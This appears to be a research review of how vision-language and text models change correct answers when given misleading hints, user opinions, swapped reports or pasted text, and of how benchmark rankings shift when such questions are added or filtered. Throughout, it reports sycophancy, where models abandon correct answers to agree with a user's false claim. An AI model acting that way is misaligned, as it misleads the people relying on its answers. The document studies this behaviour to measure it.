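GPT-5 flipped about twice as often as Janus-Pro with swapped reports, but Janus-Pro flipped about seven times as often as GPT-5 with short hints. Janus-Pro may have made little use of the reports, but a short hint that directly addresses the question is easy to repeat.

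GPT-5's figure calls for some caution because Rahman and colleagues list identical accuracies for the model with and without false hints in each of the six image categories. This is probably a copying error, but they calculated separately the share of answers that went from right to wrong. GPT-5 also graded the answers, although its grades matched human judgment in about 99% of a sample of 200.

### What happens without images

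Studies of text-only models are only an analogy, since these models have no picture that could conflict with the user's text. But the studies include tests on many more questions and help separate two kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models about 42,600 factual questions with short answers. They repeated each question with a user's wrong opinion and with a correct one, worded in 21 ways. The more accurate models tended to change a smaller share of their correct answers to wrong ones after a wrong opinion. The correlation between accuracy and this share was −0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.91 to −0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

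Accuracy had an even stronger correlation, −0.80, with the share of correct answers that models changed to wrong ones after seeing a *correct* opinion. Less accurate models seem to change their answers more readily whenever the prompt changes, so some of their apparent sycophancy may be instability. But on average, models changed 19.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones after seeing a wrong opinion and only 4.5% after seeing a correct one, so instability can't explain most of the flips.

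Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, but most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. They were no better at correcting their own errors when the user supported a different wrong answer.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, looked for the same relation within each model. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the same questions in six languages, 100 from each of two benchmarks. After each answer, a scripted user objected without proposing an alternative answer, for example by saying that most people disagreed.

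In all six combinations of model and benchmark, the model abandoned more of its correct answers in languages where it was more accurate, with reported correlations from 0.62 to 0.83. The pattern is clearest for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was right 70% of the time in English and abandoned 64% of those answers. In Japanese it was right 60% of the time and abandoned only 10%.

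The evidence is weaker than those correlations imply. Each correlation is based on only six languages, and when Pokharel and Agrawal ran a statistical model as a check, it showed a clear association in just one of the six combinations. Recalculating the correlations from the published accuracies and flip rates gives 0.43 to 0.81 for five combinations, but −0.15 for the sixth, GPT-5.4 mini on the other benchmark, where the study reports 0.83.

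### Why the sign can change

Among the three models, the more accurate ones flipped less. GPT-5.4 mini was the most accurate and flipped on 21–23% of the questions it had answered correctly, depending on the benchmark. Qwen came second on accuracy and flipped on 35–42%, and Llama was the least accurate and flipped on 49–64%. This reverses the pattern across languages within a model, where accuracy and flipping can rise together.

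The two results are compatible because different things vary in each comparison. Models differ in almost everything, including size, data and how much effort the developer put into making them resist pressure. Developers with the resources to make a model more accurate can often make it steadier too, even if neither improvement causes the other. Most of these factors are fixed when comparing languages within one model. Qwen may have been trained to be agreeable mostly in English, the language in which it was also most accurate, which could explain its results. Pokharel and Agrawal didn't test this.

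Here too, the relationship usually reverses within a single model, which flips less often on easier questions. In the study by Seo and colleagues, wrong opinions overturned 47% of correct answers to the hardest science questions and 11% of those to the easiest. *PENDULUM* shows the same pattern with images. A false hint cut Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy from 43% to 3% on puzzle pictures, but only from 79% to 77% on pictures of text. Confidence probably explains the link between difficulty and flipping, as with harmless rewordings.

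None of these comparisons shows that accuracy itself makes a model resistant or fragile. Testing that would require changing one and seeing whether the other changed too. Dang and colleagues came close to this when they trained the twelve open models on 2,000 examples containing misleading statements. The average flip rate under bald false statements fell from 67% to 7%, while accuracy rose by only about five points, so resistance can evidently change a lot with little change in accuracy.

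This training may have taught the models to ignore hints rather than to check them against the image. On SEED-Bench, a general benchmark, stating the right answer corrected about 82% of the models' wrong answers before training and about 16% after.

### Where the hypothesis holds

In the table, a negative correlation means that more accurate models flipped less. Seo and colleagues published their figure, which is an ordinary correlation. The others are rank correlations calculated from the studies' results for each model.

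| Study | Models | Misleading text | Flips counted among | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 | Four rounds of persuasion | Questions all models got right | −0.61 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 24 | A user's wrong opinion | All questions | −0.57 |
| Dang and colleagues | 17 | A stated wrong answer | Correct baseline answers | −0.57 |
| Dang and colleagues | 17 | A subtler hint | Correct baseline answers | −0.38 |
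| Rahman and colleagues | 5 | A user's false hint | Correct baseline answers | −0.90 |
| Le and colleagues | 6 | A description of a wrong option | Correct baseline answers (minimum rate) | −0.31 to 0.71 |
| Restrepo and colleagues | 6 | Another patient's report | Correct baseline answers | 0.52 |
| Seo and colleagues (text-only) | 14 | A user's wrong opinion | Correct baseline answers | −0.73 |
| Pokharel and Agrawal (text-only) | 3 | An objection with no alternative | Correct baseline answers | −1.00 |

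Removing Janus-Pro lowers the correlation for the swapped reports from 0.52 to 0.15. The rows are also not independent tests, because versions of Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and GPT recur throughout.

The fourth column matters because the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) defines one score as the chance that a model follows the text in a conflict, given that it was right without one, and another, the gap, as baseline accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly both with and without the conflict. A model that gets 90% right and loses 10% of those answers has a gap of 9 points, while one that gets 50% right and loses 16% of those answers has a gap of 8 points. The second model looks slightly sturdier by this measure, although it flips more easily.

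The first hypothesis looks wrong when users insist on a wrong answer. Accuracy and flipping are negatively correlated in every such comparison, with and without images, although too loosely to predict how any particular model will behave. The hypothesis may be partly right when models are given false descriptions or documents. Larger versions of the same model often flipped more in Le and colleagues' experiment, and the results with swapped reports are weak evidence in the same direction. But in *MC-CXR*, the model that read chest X-rays best also stayed the most accurate when Lee and colleagues added false notes.

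The distinction makes sense if better models have learned both to stand by their answers and to use documents. Testing this would require giving many models the same false claim twice, once as a user's opinion and once as a report.

The hypothesis also remains largely untested for models that reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, and Le and colleagues asked models to reply with only the letter of an option. In Pokharel and Agrawal's text-only experiment, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 13 to 33 percentage points when they were asked to think step by step. None of the comparisons in the table includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

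Even if accuracy and fragility were reliably correlated, no single ranking of models by fragility would hold across tests. Mohammad and Younis built ten test sets that differed only in the proportion of misleading items that used false text pasted into the image rather than misleading scenery. As the mix changed, pairs of models swapped places, and the researchers could predict many of the swaps from how each model had reacted to each kind of cue alone. The wording of the pasted text also mattered. For six models, a new template changed answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from a single earlier template.

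## Theory: why accuracy and fragility can rise together

In the swapped-report experiment, the more accurate models seemed to flip more easily, but in most other comparisons they flipped less. The same arithmetic can produce both results, depending on how good the text is, how well the models read images, and whether the baseline questions include any text.

### A calculation with three numbers

Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions, each with an image and a text. A model follows the text on a share t of the questions and the image on the rest. It is right with probability a when it follows the text and with probability b when it follows the image, so

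baseline accuracy = ta + (1 − t)b

The tester then replaces every text with one that supports the opposite answer. A text that used to lead the model to the right answer now leads it to the wrong one, and vice versa, so

accuracy under opposite text = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

In the table, a is 83% throughout, while b is 68% in one case and 95% in the other. The first two values come from Restrepo and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 83% from the text alone and 68% from the X-ray alone. All results are percentages.

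| Share following text (t) | Baseline, b = 68 | Opposite text, b = 68 | Baseline, b = 95 | Opposite text, b = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 68 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 75.5 | 42.5 | 89 | 56 |
| 1 | 83 | 17 | 83 | 17 |

When b is 68%, a model that ignores the image has the highest baseline accuracy and the lowest accuracy under opposite text. When b is 95%, ignoring the image lowers both scores, and the most accurate model is the one that no text can mislead.

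Going from t = 0 to t = 1 changes baseline accuracy by a − b and accuracy under opposite text by 1 − a − b. If the text and the image are both better than guessing, accuracy under opposite text always falls, but baseline accuracy rises only if a is larger than b. Among models that differ only in t, whether fragility rises or falls as baseline accuracy increases therefore depends on whether the text or the model's own reading of the image is more accurate on that test.

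Models also differ in a and b. At t = 0.5, a model that becomes 10 points better at reading text gains 5 points at baseline and loses 5 under opposite text, while a model that becomes 10 points better at reading images gains 5 points in both conditions. So a developer can make a model both more accurate and more fragile by improving its reading comprehension, without making it rely more on text.

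The accuracies that Restrepo and colleagues published give rough estimates of t. According to the two formulas, replacing the text should lower accuracy by t(2a − 1). GPT-5 lost 65 points with a = 83%, so t = 0.98. Replacing the X-ray instead should lower agreement with the original answer by (1 − t)(2b − 1). GPT-5 lost 1 point with b = 67%, so t = 0.97. The same calculations for Gemini 3 Pro give 1.00 and 0.97, so both models followed the text almost every time.

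If t is close to 1, baseline accuracy is close to a and accuracy under opposite text is close to 1 − a, so the two should add up to about 100%. For the six models that have both figures published, the sums range from 98% to 105%. Among such models, the one with the highest baseline accuracy has to score lowest after the swap. The experiment is good evidence that these models followed the text, but a model could hardly have scored well both before and after the swap unless it read X-rays much better than GPT-5 did.

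The calculation assumes that the model picks a source regardless of the question, so baseline accuracy lies between a and b. But a model that relied on whichever source was clearer in each case could beat both. GPT-4V Turbo did this on the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained nothing from the X-rays.

### Text that was there from the start

In this calculation, accuracy and fragility are linked only because the baseline questions include helpful text. In most of the other comparisons, the tester first asked about an image alone and then added a user's wrong opinion. Baseline accuracy is then b, no matter how readily the model follows text. If the added text is always wrong and the model follows it on a share t of the questions, accuracy falls to (1 − t)b and the negative flip rate is t.

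These formulas don't connect t to b, so any correlation between them must come from something else that varies across models, such as the developer's resources, which may explain the negative correlations in the tests with insistent users.

The experiment by Le and colleagues is harder to explain, because the larger models tended to flip more even though the baseline had no text. They suggest that larger models make more use of plausible evidence, and this still seems the most likely reason.

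### Dividing by the wrong number

Restrepo and colleagues published flip rates that are too low to be consistent with the models' accuracies. They report 61.9% for GPT-5 and 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the rates should be at least 78% and 80%, respectively.

They probably divided by all the questions instead of by the correct baseline answers. The paper they cite for the measure, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), is about updated models that get wrong what the old version got right, and its formula divides by all the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by exactly 66 points, as this explanation predicts if no wrong answers became right. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 65 points, about three more than a flip rate of 61.9% allows even on this explanation. GPT-5 ran at its default temperature, which makes answers vary between runs, so the flip rate and the accuracies may come from different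 runs.

The denominator matters because a flip rate over all questions can't exceed baseline accuracy. If misleading text flipped exactly three quarters of each model's correct answers, the rate over all questions would be 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for Janus-Pro. The correlation between accuracy and flip rate would then be 1, even though no model was more fragile than another.

Dividing the published rates by baseline accuracy corrects for this, if the explanation is right. The table gives percentages.

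| Model | Baseline accuracy | Published flip rate | Recalculated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 75 | 62.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 66.0 | 80 |
| MedGemma | 76 | 59.9 | 79 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 62.1 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 61.9 | 75 |
| Janus-Pro | 66 | 31.3 | 47 |

Llama 3.2, the second least accurate model, now flips most. GPT-5, which tied for the highest accuracy, drops to fifth, or to fourth if its flip rate is set to the 78% its accuracies require. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate falls from 0.52 to 0.12, or to 0.20 with GPT-5 at 78%. Without Janus-Pro, the correlation is −0.56, or −0.41 with GPT-5 at 78%. With five or six models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but the published rates clearly don't support the remark that the strongest models were often among the most vulnerable.

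Janus-Pro still flips least by a wide margin, but this may reflect poor reading of the text rather than better use of the X-ray. A model that relied only on the text and was right 66% of the time would score 34% after the swap, and its flip rate could be as low as 48%. The recalculated flip rate for Janus-Pro is 47%.

### When following the text is reasonable

A model that flips often may be following a sensible policy that scores badly on the test. Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging that policy. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is right to the probability that it is wrong, and an ideal observer with two independent sources of evidence adds their log-odds.

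GPT-5 was 83% accurate from the text alone (log-odds of 1.59) and 67% accurate from the X-ray alone (log-odds of 0.71). When the two disagree, the log-odds favor the text by 1.59 − 0.71 = 0.88, which gives the text a 71% chance of being right if the two sources err independently. An observer who knew only these averages should follow the text in every disagreement and would score 83%, the same as GPT-5. A better observer would also consider how clear each X-ray and text was.

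*The Illusion of Grounding* (November 2026) applied this standard case by case. The experiment used 2,000 questions about photographs, such as the color of a bus, each with a caption that stated the right answer. In the conflict version, the caption stated a similar but wrong answer. Four open models chose between the image's answer and the caption's, and the researchers calculated the log-odds of the caption's answer under four conditions:

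- with a blank image and no caption;
- with the photograph and no caption;
- with a blank image and the false caption;
- with both the photograph and the false caption.

The first condition captures the model's preference for one answer before it has any evidence. Subtracting it from the other three leaves the effect of the image (x_I), the effect of the text (x_T) and their joint effect (y). The researchers then estimated two weights for each model, using sharp and blurred photographs:

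y = w_I × x_I + w_T × x_T

An ideal observer gives each a weight of 1. If a photograph is too blurred for the model to read, x_I is close to zero and the ideal observer follows the caption too. A model therefore isn't penalized for following a clear caption when it can't read the image.

The last column of the next table shows the percentage of the model's correct baseline answers that it changed to match the false caption. Accuracies are also percentages.

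| Model | Baseline accuracy | Weight on image | Weight on text | Text weight ÷ image weight | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 92.5 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 71.4 |

The four baseline accuracies are within two points of each other, yet LLaVA-0.5B lost twice as large a share of its correct answers as InternVL3-8B. The captions stated the answer, which probably explains why such a small model scored 92.5%. Baseline accuracy could therefore hardly distinguish a model that read the photograph from one that read the caption. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on 500 of the questions, scored 96.8% at baseline and lost 34.1% of its correct answers.

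The two LLaVA models gave text more weight than their own reading of the image justified, while InternVL3 gave it less. These weights summarize fairly irregular behavior, since adding the effects of image and text, as an ideal observer would, explained only 35–56% of the variation in the models' answers.

Some of the apparent trust in text also seems to have been a preference for a particular answer, whether it came from the caption or the photograph. The researchers matched questions in pairs, so that one might have a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog, and the other a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat. On 28–41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer to both questions, agreeing with the caption once and with the photograph once.

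In the same experiment, the researchers tried a rule that discarded the caption whenever it changed the model's answer. The rule raised accuracy by 19–44 points when the caption was false, but lowered it by 47–53 points when the caption was true and the photograph was heavily blurred. Whether it is better to defer to the caption therefore depends on the quality of the image as well as on how often the text is wrong.

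A model can follow text because the text is more informative than the image or because the model gives text too much weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these causes in four other open models. They replaced words in the text at random, blurred the images, and measured how the models' preferences changed. With unaltered inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because a sentence states the answer while an image needs interpretation.

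On a set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two thirds as much weight as images. But the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong as the image evidence, so text still had nearly twice as much influence on the answer. A conflict test that only counted answers would have made this model look biased toward text.

Barua and colleagues also predicted the models' preferences considerably better by adding weighted evidence from both sources than by assuming that a model follows the source it is more confident about. The share t in the simple calculation is thus the net result of many blended decisions, and it changes with the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Modalities Conflict* that each of six models followed text less and less as the text became harder to interpret relative to the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but largely because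 more of the images were easy for it. When text and image were equally clear, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for the image.

More accurate models may weigh evidence better, which would make them less fragile. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports experiments in which six models read a length from a picture of a ruler and from a sentence. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the ruler worst had weights furthest below the ideal. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, likewise found that among nine models, the more accurate ones generally adjusted more sensibly when images became blurred or the context changed.

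GPT-5 Mini was an exception. It could work out distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description, but it gave too much weight to the picture when it had both. These tests measure estimation from noisy evidence that isn't meant to mislead, so they provide little information about how a model would respond to a false statement made with confidence.

### Expecting five fingers

A model's expectations can work like a report that is usually right. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the heart points to, about 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. The models averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare variants, while three medical students scored 91% and 83%.

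When the models got an atypical image wrong, they usually gave the textbook answer. For instance, when the patient had a single fused kidney, they answered "two" in 96% of cases. Mayer and colleagues define a model's bias rate as the share of atypical images on which it gives the textbook answer.

Across the 25 models, accuracy on typical images correlates at about 0.70 with the bias rate but only 0.10 with accuracy on atypical images. Four weak models account for part of the 0.70 correlation. Among the 21 models that scored above 60% on typical images, the correlations are 0.43 and −0.20, respectively. Accuracy on typical images is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on atypical ones, and models with higher typical accuracy tend to have a stronger bias toward the textbook answer.

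Part of this is unavoidable, because the textbook answer is by definition correct on the typical images. A program that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the typical images and 0% on the others, with a bias rate of 100%. The study is therefore a clear example of how a shortcut can raise accuracy and fragility together, but weaker evidence about each model's visual ability.

Whether the shortcut helps depends on how common atypical anatomy is among the patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% on typical images and 25% on atypical ones, while GPT-5 scored 80% and 44%. GPT-5 has the higher overall accuracy on the benchmark, where half the images are atypical. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have the higher accuracy if fewer than about 35% were atypical. A horseshoe kidney, for example, occurs in roughly 1 person in 500, so Gemini 2.5 Flash would be more accurate overall in an ordinary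 clinic. But missing a variant may harm a patient far more than a wrong answer about normal anatomy.

The researchers also reversed the expectation by telling three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy. They named the atypical answer and asked for a different one only if the image gave direct evidence for it. This hint was correct for the atypical images and false for the typical ones.

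| Model | Atypical, no hint | Atypical, true hint | Typical, no hint | Typical, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95 | 80 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 82 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 50 | 67 | 57 |

On the typical images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must each have lost at least 47% of their correct answers, and Llama 4 Maverick at least 15%. The two more accurate models were more easily misled, as the first hypothesis predicts, and they also gained much more from true hints. With three models, this evidence is only suggestive. But the text was absent at baseline, as in the results of Le and colleagues, so the arithmetic of the swapped reports can't explain the pattern.

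The wording of the question can reverse this habit. In a small follow-up, Mayer and colleagues asked for clinical decisions, such as whether to call a second team for a delivery. GPT-5 scored 89% on atypical images and 23% on typical ones. The models tended to choose the cautious option, which was right only when the anatomy was unusual.

### Accuracy on the line, and off it

Earlier research on image classifiers suggests when to expect each pattern. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained over 3,000 models and tested each on new images similar to its training data and on images from a different source. In most cases, accuracy on the first set predicted accuracy on the second almost perfectly. One comparison used 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. After the researchers rescaled the accuracies to stretch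 out differences near 0% and 100%, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test.

One dataset where the line didn't hold was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test cancer detection. Models that scored 95% on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

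Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely. They trained many versions of the same classifiers for different lengths of time and pushed some of them to rely on different features of the images. Within these groups, some versions did better at the new hospital and worse at the old ones. They also found inverse patterns, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

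They explain this with two kinds of feature. A robust feature has the same relation to the right answer everywhere, while a spurious feature is informative in the training data and misleading elsewhere. For a simple linear predictor, they prove that if the data change enough, using one more spurious feature reduces the error on the original data and increases it on the new data. The swapped reports are an extreme case, because the text predicts the right answer at baseline and the wrong one after the swap. Relying on the text therefore raises accuracy at baseline and lowers it after the swap, as in the calculation with three numbers.

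Teney and colleagues also order the patterns by the size of the change. Small changes tend to keep the positive relation, larger ones blur it, and severe ones can reverse it. The chest X-ray results broadly fit this ordering. Reworded prompts and old reports left most of the useful text intact, and the most accurate models handled them best. The swapped reports reversed the meaning of the text, and those models lost their advantage.

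The comparison has limits because GPT-5's training data are undisclosed. A classifier trained on one dataset has a clear "before" and "after", but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much a false report differs from the data GPT-5 was trained on.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation between accuracy and robustness. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose color usually matched the label. Models that did better on data like their training set also did better when color became less informative if few labels were wrong, but did worse if many were, unless training stopped before the models memorized the errors. Medical models that learn from automatically extracted labels, some of which are wrong, might have the same problem, but nobody has tested this in the experiments on misleading text.

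Finally, researchers can miss an inverse relation because of which models they compare. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten rounds, the downward slope vanished. The remaining models formed a vertical strip on the plot, with nearly equal accuracy on the original data but very different accuracy at the new hospital. The four models in *The Illusion of Grounding* form a similar strip, with baseline accuracies between 92.5% and 94.2%. A correlation calculated over so narrow a range cannot show whether accuracy and fragility rise together.

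## Re-scored benchmarks: what happens to the ranking

A leaderboard ranks models on one mix of questions. Researchers who removed the questions that models could answer without the image found that scores fell but the ranking stayed much the same. When researchers instead added more questions on which the scenery or a piece of text suggests a wrong answer, the model that had looked most accurate sometimes did worse than a model picked at random.

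### Where two models change places

Suppose that a share d of the questions in a test are misleading, and that each model has one error rate on the misleading questions and a lower one on the rest. Its overall error is a weighted average of the two, which is a straight line in d:

overall error = ordinary error + d × (misleading error − ordinary error)

Model A gets 5% of ordinary questions and 65% of misleading ones wrong, so its overall error is 5% + 0.6d, where d is the share of questions that are misleading. Model B gets 10% and 30% wrong, so its overall error is 10% + 0.2d. Figures in the table are percentages.

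| Share of misleading questions (d) | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 35 | 20 |

The lines cross at d = 12.5%. Model A is the better choice below that point and model B above it. Any leaderboard that gives each model a single score must therefore rank the pair wrongly on one side of that point.

Everyday questions probably favor model A. Mohammad and Younis looked at 492 questions from VQA v2 that people had written about whether an object was in a photograph, and only 6.7% asked about an absent object that the scene made likely. But a building inspector who uses a model to check for safety equipment asks mostly about objects that belong in the scene, so whenever one is missing, the scene suggests the wrong answer.

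### Choosing a model by reliance and shift

Mohammad and Younis used this straight line to develop a method for choosing models, which they call Shift-Reliance Alignment. They tested it on 40 open models with yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph.

To measure how easily scenery misleads a model, the researchers took 100 labeled photographs and digitally erased an object from each, leaving the things usually found with it. For instance, they might erase the keyboard from a desk and ask whether there is a keyboard. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object, such as a zebra, in the same edited photograph. A model's reliance on scenery is its error on the first kind of question minus its error on the second. The subtraction removes mistakes caused by the editing or by a tendency to answer yes. To test misleading text, they pasted in a sentence denying that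 a visible object was there, and used a sentence confirming it as the control.

Reliance is then the slope of the line, and the model's error on 200 ordinary questions is its starting point. A separate program estimates d, called the shift, from the new images. The method picks the model with the lowest predicted error without running any candidate on those images, but it needs 650 to 1,200 labeled examples from the new collection to measure how often the program is wrong.

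Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which models would be misled by scenery. Across 18 models, the error rate on questions about random objects had a rank correlation of −0.15 with how often a model reported absent objects that the scene suggested. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.35. The two measures also differ in that the first counts every kind of error and the second counts only false "yes" answers, so a model that tends to answer "no" gains more in the second ranking.

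The researchers pre-registered the main test of the method, fixing the method, their predictions and the 21 candidates before downloading the images. In each test, 80% of the questions were misleading. The table gives the chosen model's error, in percent, on photographs from three public collections.

| Collection | Chosen by ordinary error | Chosen by reliance and shift | Random choice | Best candidate |
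|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 31.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 18.8 |
| Objects365 | 29.3 | 17.6 | 25.4 | 17.1 |
| COCO | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 4.2 |

On OpenImages and Objects365 combined, the method cut the error from 30.4% to 18.8%. The model with the fewest ordinary errors did worse on these datasets than an average candidate. On COCO the two choices tied, although the researchers had predicted an improvement.

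This is weaker support for a general link between accuracy and fragility than it looks, because every comparison involved the same two models. Selecting by ordinary error always gave InternVL3-14B, and selecting by reliance and shift always gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3-14B's reliance on scenery was 21 points higher, so it fits the idea of an accurate but fragile model. A much simpler rule, choosing the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, would also have selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over 78 other test sets, though, that rule's choice averaged 4.4 points more error than the best candidate, compared with 2.2 for reliance and shift and 4.6 for ordinary error.

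The straight line can give wrong predictions, as it did for COCO. COCO had the same share of misleading questions as the other collections, but its questions were much easier. All 21 candidates answered about 70% of its misleading questions correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The method predicted an average error of 35.2% on the new COCO images, but the actual average was 7.7%. A crossing point calculated for one set of photographs may therefore be badly off for another, even if d is known exactly.

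Mistakes in the answer key also caused some of the errors recorded in these tests. After an audit removed questions with doubtful labels from an earlier OpenImages test, InternVL3-14B's error rate fell from 31.2% to 21.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 18.4% to 9.1%. The gap between them hardly changed.

### Turning up the share of misleading questions

Mohammad and Younis also released *CueDial*, a benchmark that lets a tester set d anywhere from 0 to 50%. It has eight families of questions, four with misleading scenery and four with misleading text in the image. As d rises, misleading questions replace ordinary ones that have the same correct answer, so the correct answer is always "yes" for half of the questions. This keeps a model's tendency to answer "yes" from being confused with its response to the cue. Each model's expected error is exactly linear in d because the misleading questions always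 come from the same pool.

The researchers drew 30 tests at each of 11 values of d and compared ways of choosing among 30 models. When pasted text denied a visible object, choosing by ordinary error picked a model 17 to 26 points worse than the best one at the least favorable value of d. Choosing by the models' confidence picked one more than 40 points worse. Misled models were still 86% confident on average, compared with 94% on clean images, so confidence did little to identify them. Choosing by reliance or shift picked a model within 3 points of the best.

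The method did less well on photographs of objects that carried a handwritten sticker naming something else. It chose the same model as selection by ordinary error, and that model had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 11.5% for the best model. The measured reliance predicted how much the stickers would mislead each model, but ordinary error on COCO photographs predicted almost nothing about error on the new photographs. With misleading scenery, methods that ran every candidate on the new images did better in three of the four families. A buyer who can run all the candidates on a few hundred labeled questions from the intended use should probably do that.

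### Filtering out questions that need no image

The best-known filtered benchmark is MMMU-Pro. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it by giving each MMMU question to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropping any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and human reviewers removed 70 of these that had no clear connection to their images. The researchers then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. In a second version, the model receives the whole question as a screenshot or photograph.

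GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, and 54.0% with the extra options. The extra options therefore lowered its score by more than twice as much as the filter did. Fewer lucky guesses alone would account for about half of that further drop.

The filter hardly changed the ranking. Across the 22 models with published scores, the rank correlation between MMMU and the filtered questions is 0.97, and the top eight models are in the same order. With the extra options, the correlation is 0.99 and no model moves more than two places. The screenshot version changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.91. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 12th to 21st and scored 14.1%, barely above guessing, perhaps because it had trouble reading the question from the screenshot.

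A likely reason for this stability is that questions answerable from text reward knowledge, which also helps on questions that need the image. For example, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewrote 1,806 questions about images so that the text named the subject and the image was unnecessary. Nearly every model's score rose by 10 to 20 points, and the order stayed broadly the same. Having to recognize the subject had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking with images mostly reflected how much they knew about it.

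Rankings may also be stable because benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, Kang and Lee (2026) removed over 97% of the questions from a collection of 43 benchmarks and still preserved the ranking of 30 models. They chose the remaining questions to preserve the ranking, so the result doesn't show that any small selection would preserve it.

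A filter can also become less effective against newer models, which may be why they could answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without the images. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this effect on a text-only exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options, without the question, and removed the items it could usually answer. On the remaining 8,128 items, again without the question, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

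### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues respond to this problem by filtering against the same models they want to compare. Their procedure, B-Clean, has three main steps:

1. Give every candidate all the questions without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Compare the candidates on the remaining questions, with the images restored.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after filtering.

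| Benchmark | Questions left | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Only 23–26% of the questions remained. The only change in the ranking was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. Asadi and colleagues take the change as a sign that answers given without looking at the images had inflated the original rankings. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been 0.4 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, so a random selection of 514 questions would have reversed their order nearly half the time.

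The swap on MMMU-Pro looks more substantial, because GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead to one point behind, a deficit of about five questions. But the scores are hard to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.0% on the full test and 68.2% on the filtered one imply that it got about 884 of the 1,302 removed questions right with the images, only slightly more than the 858 it got right without them. The full and filtered scores may come from different versions of the test, since Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question, while its standard version has up to ten.

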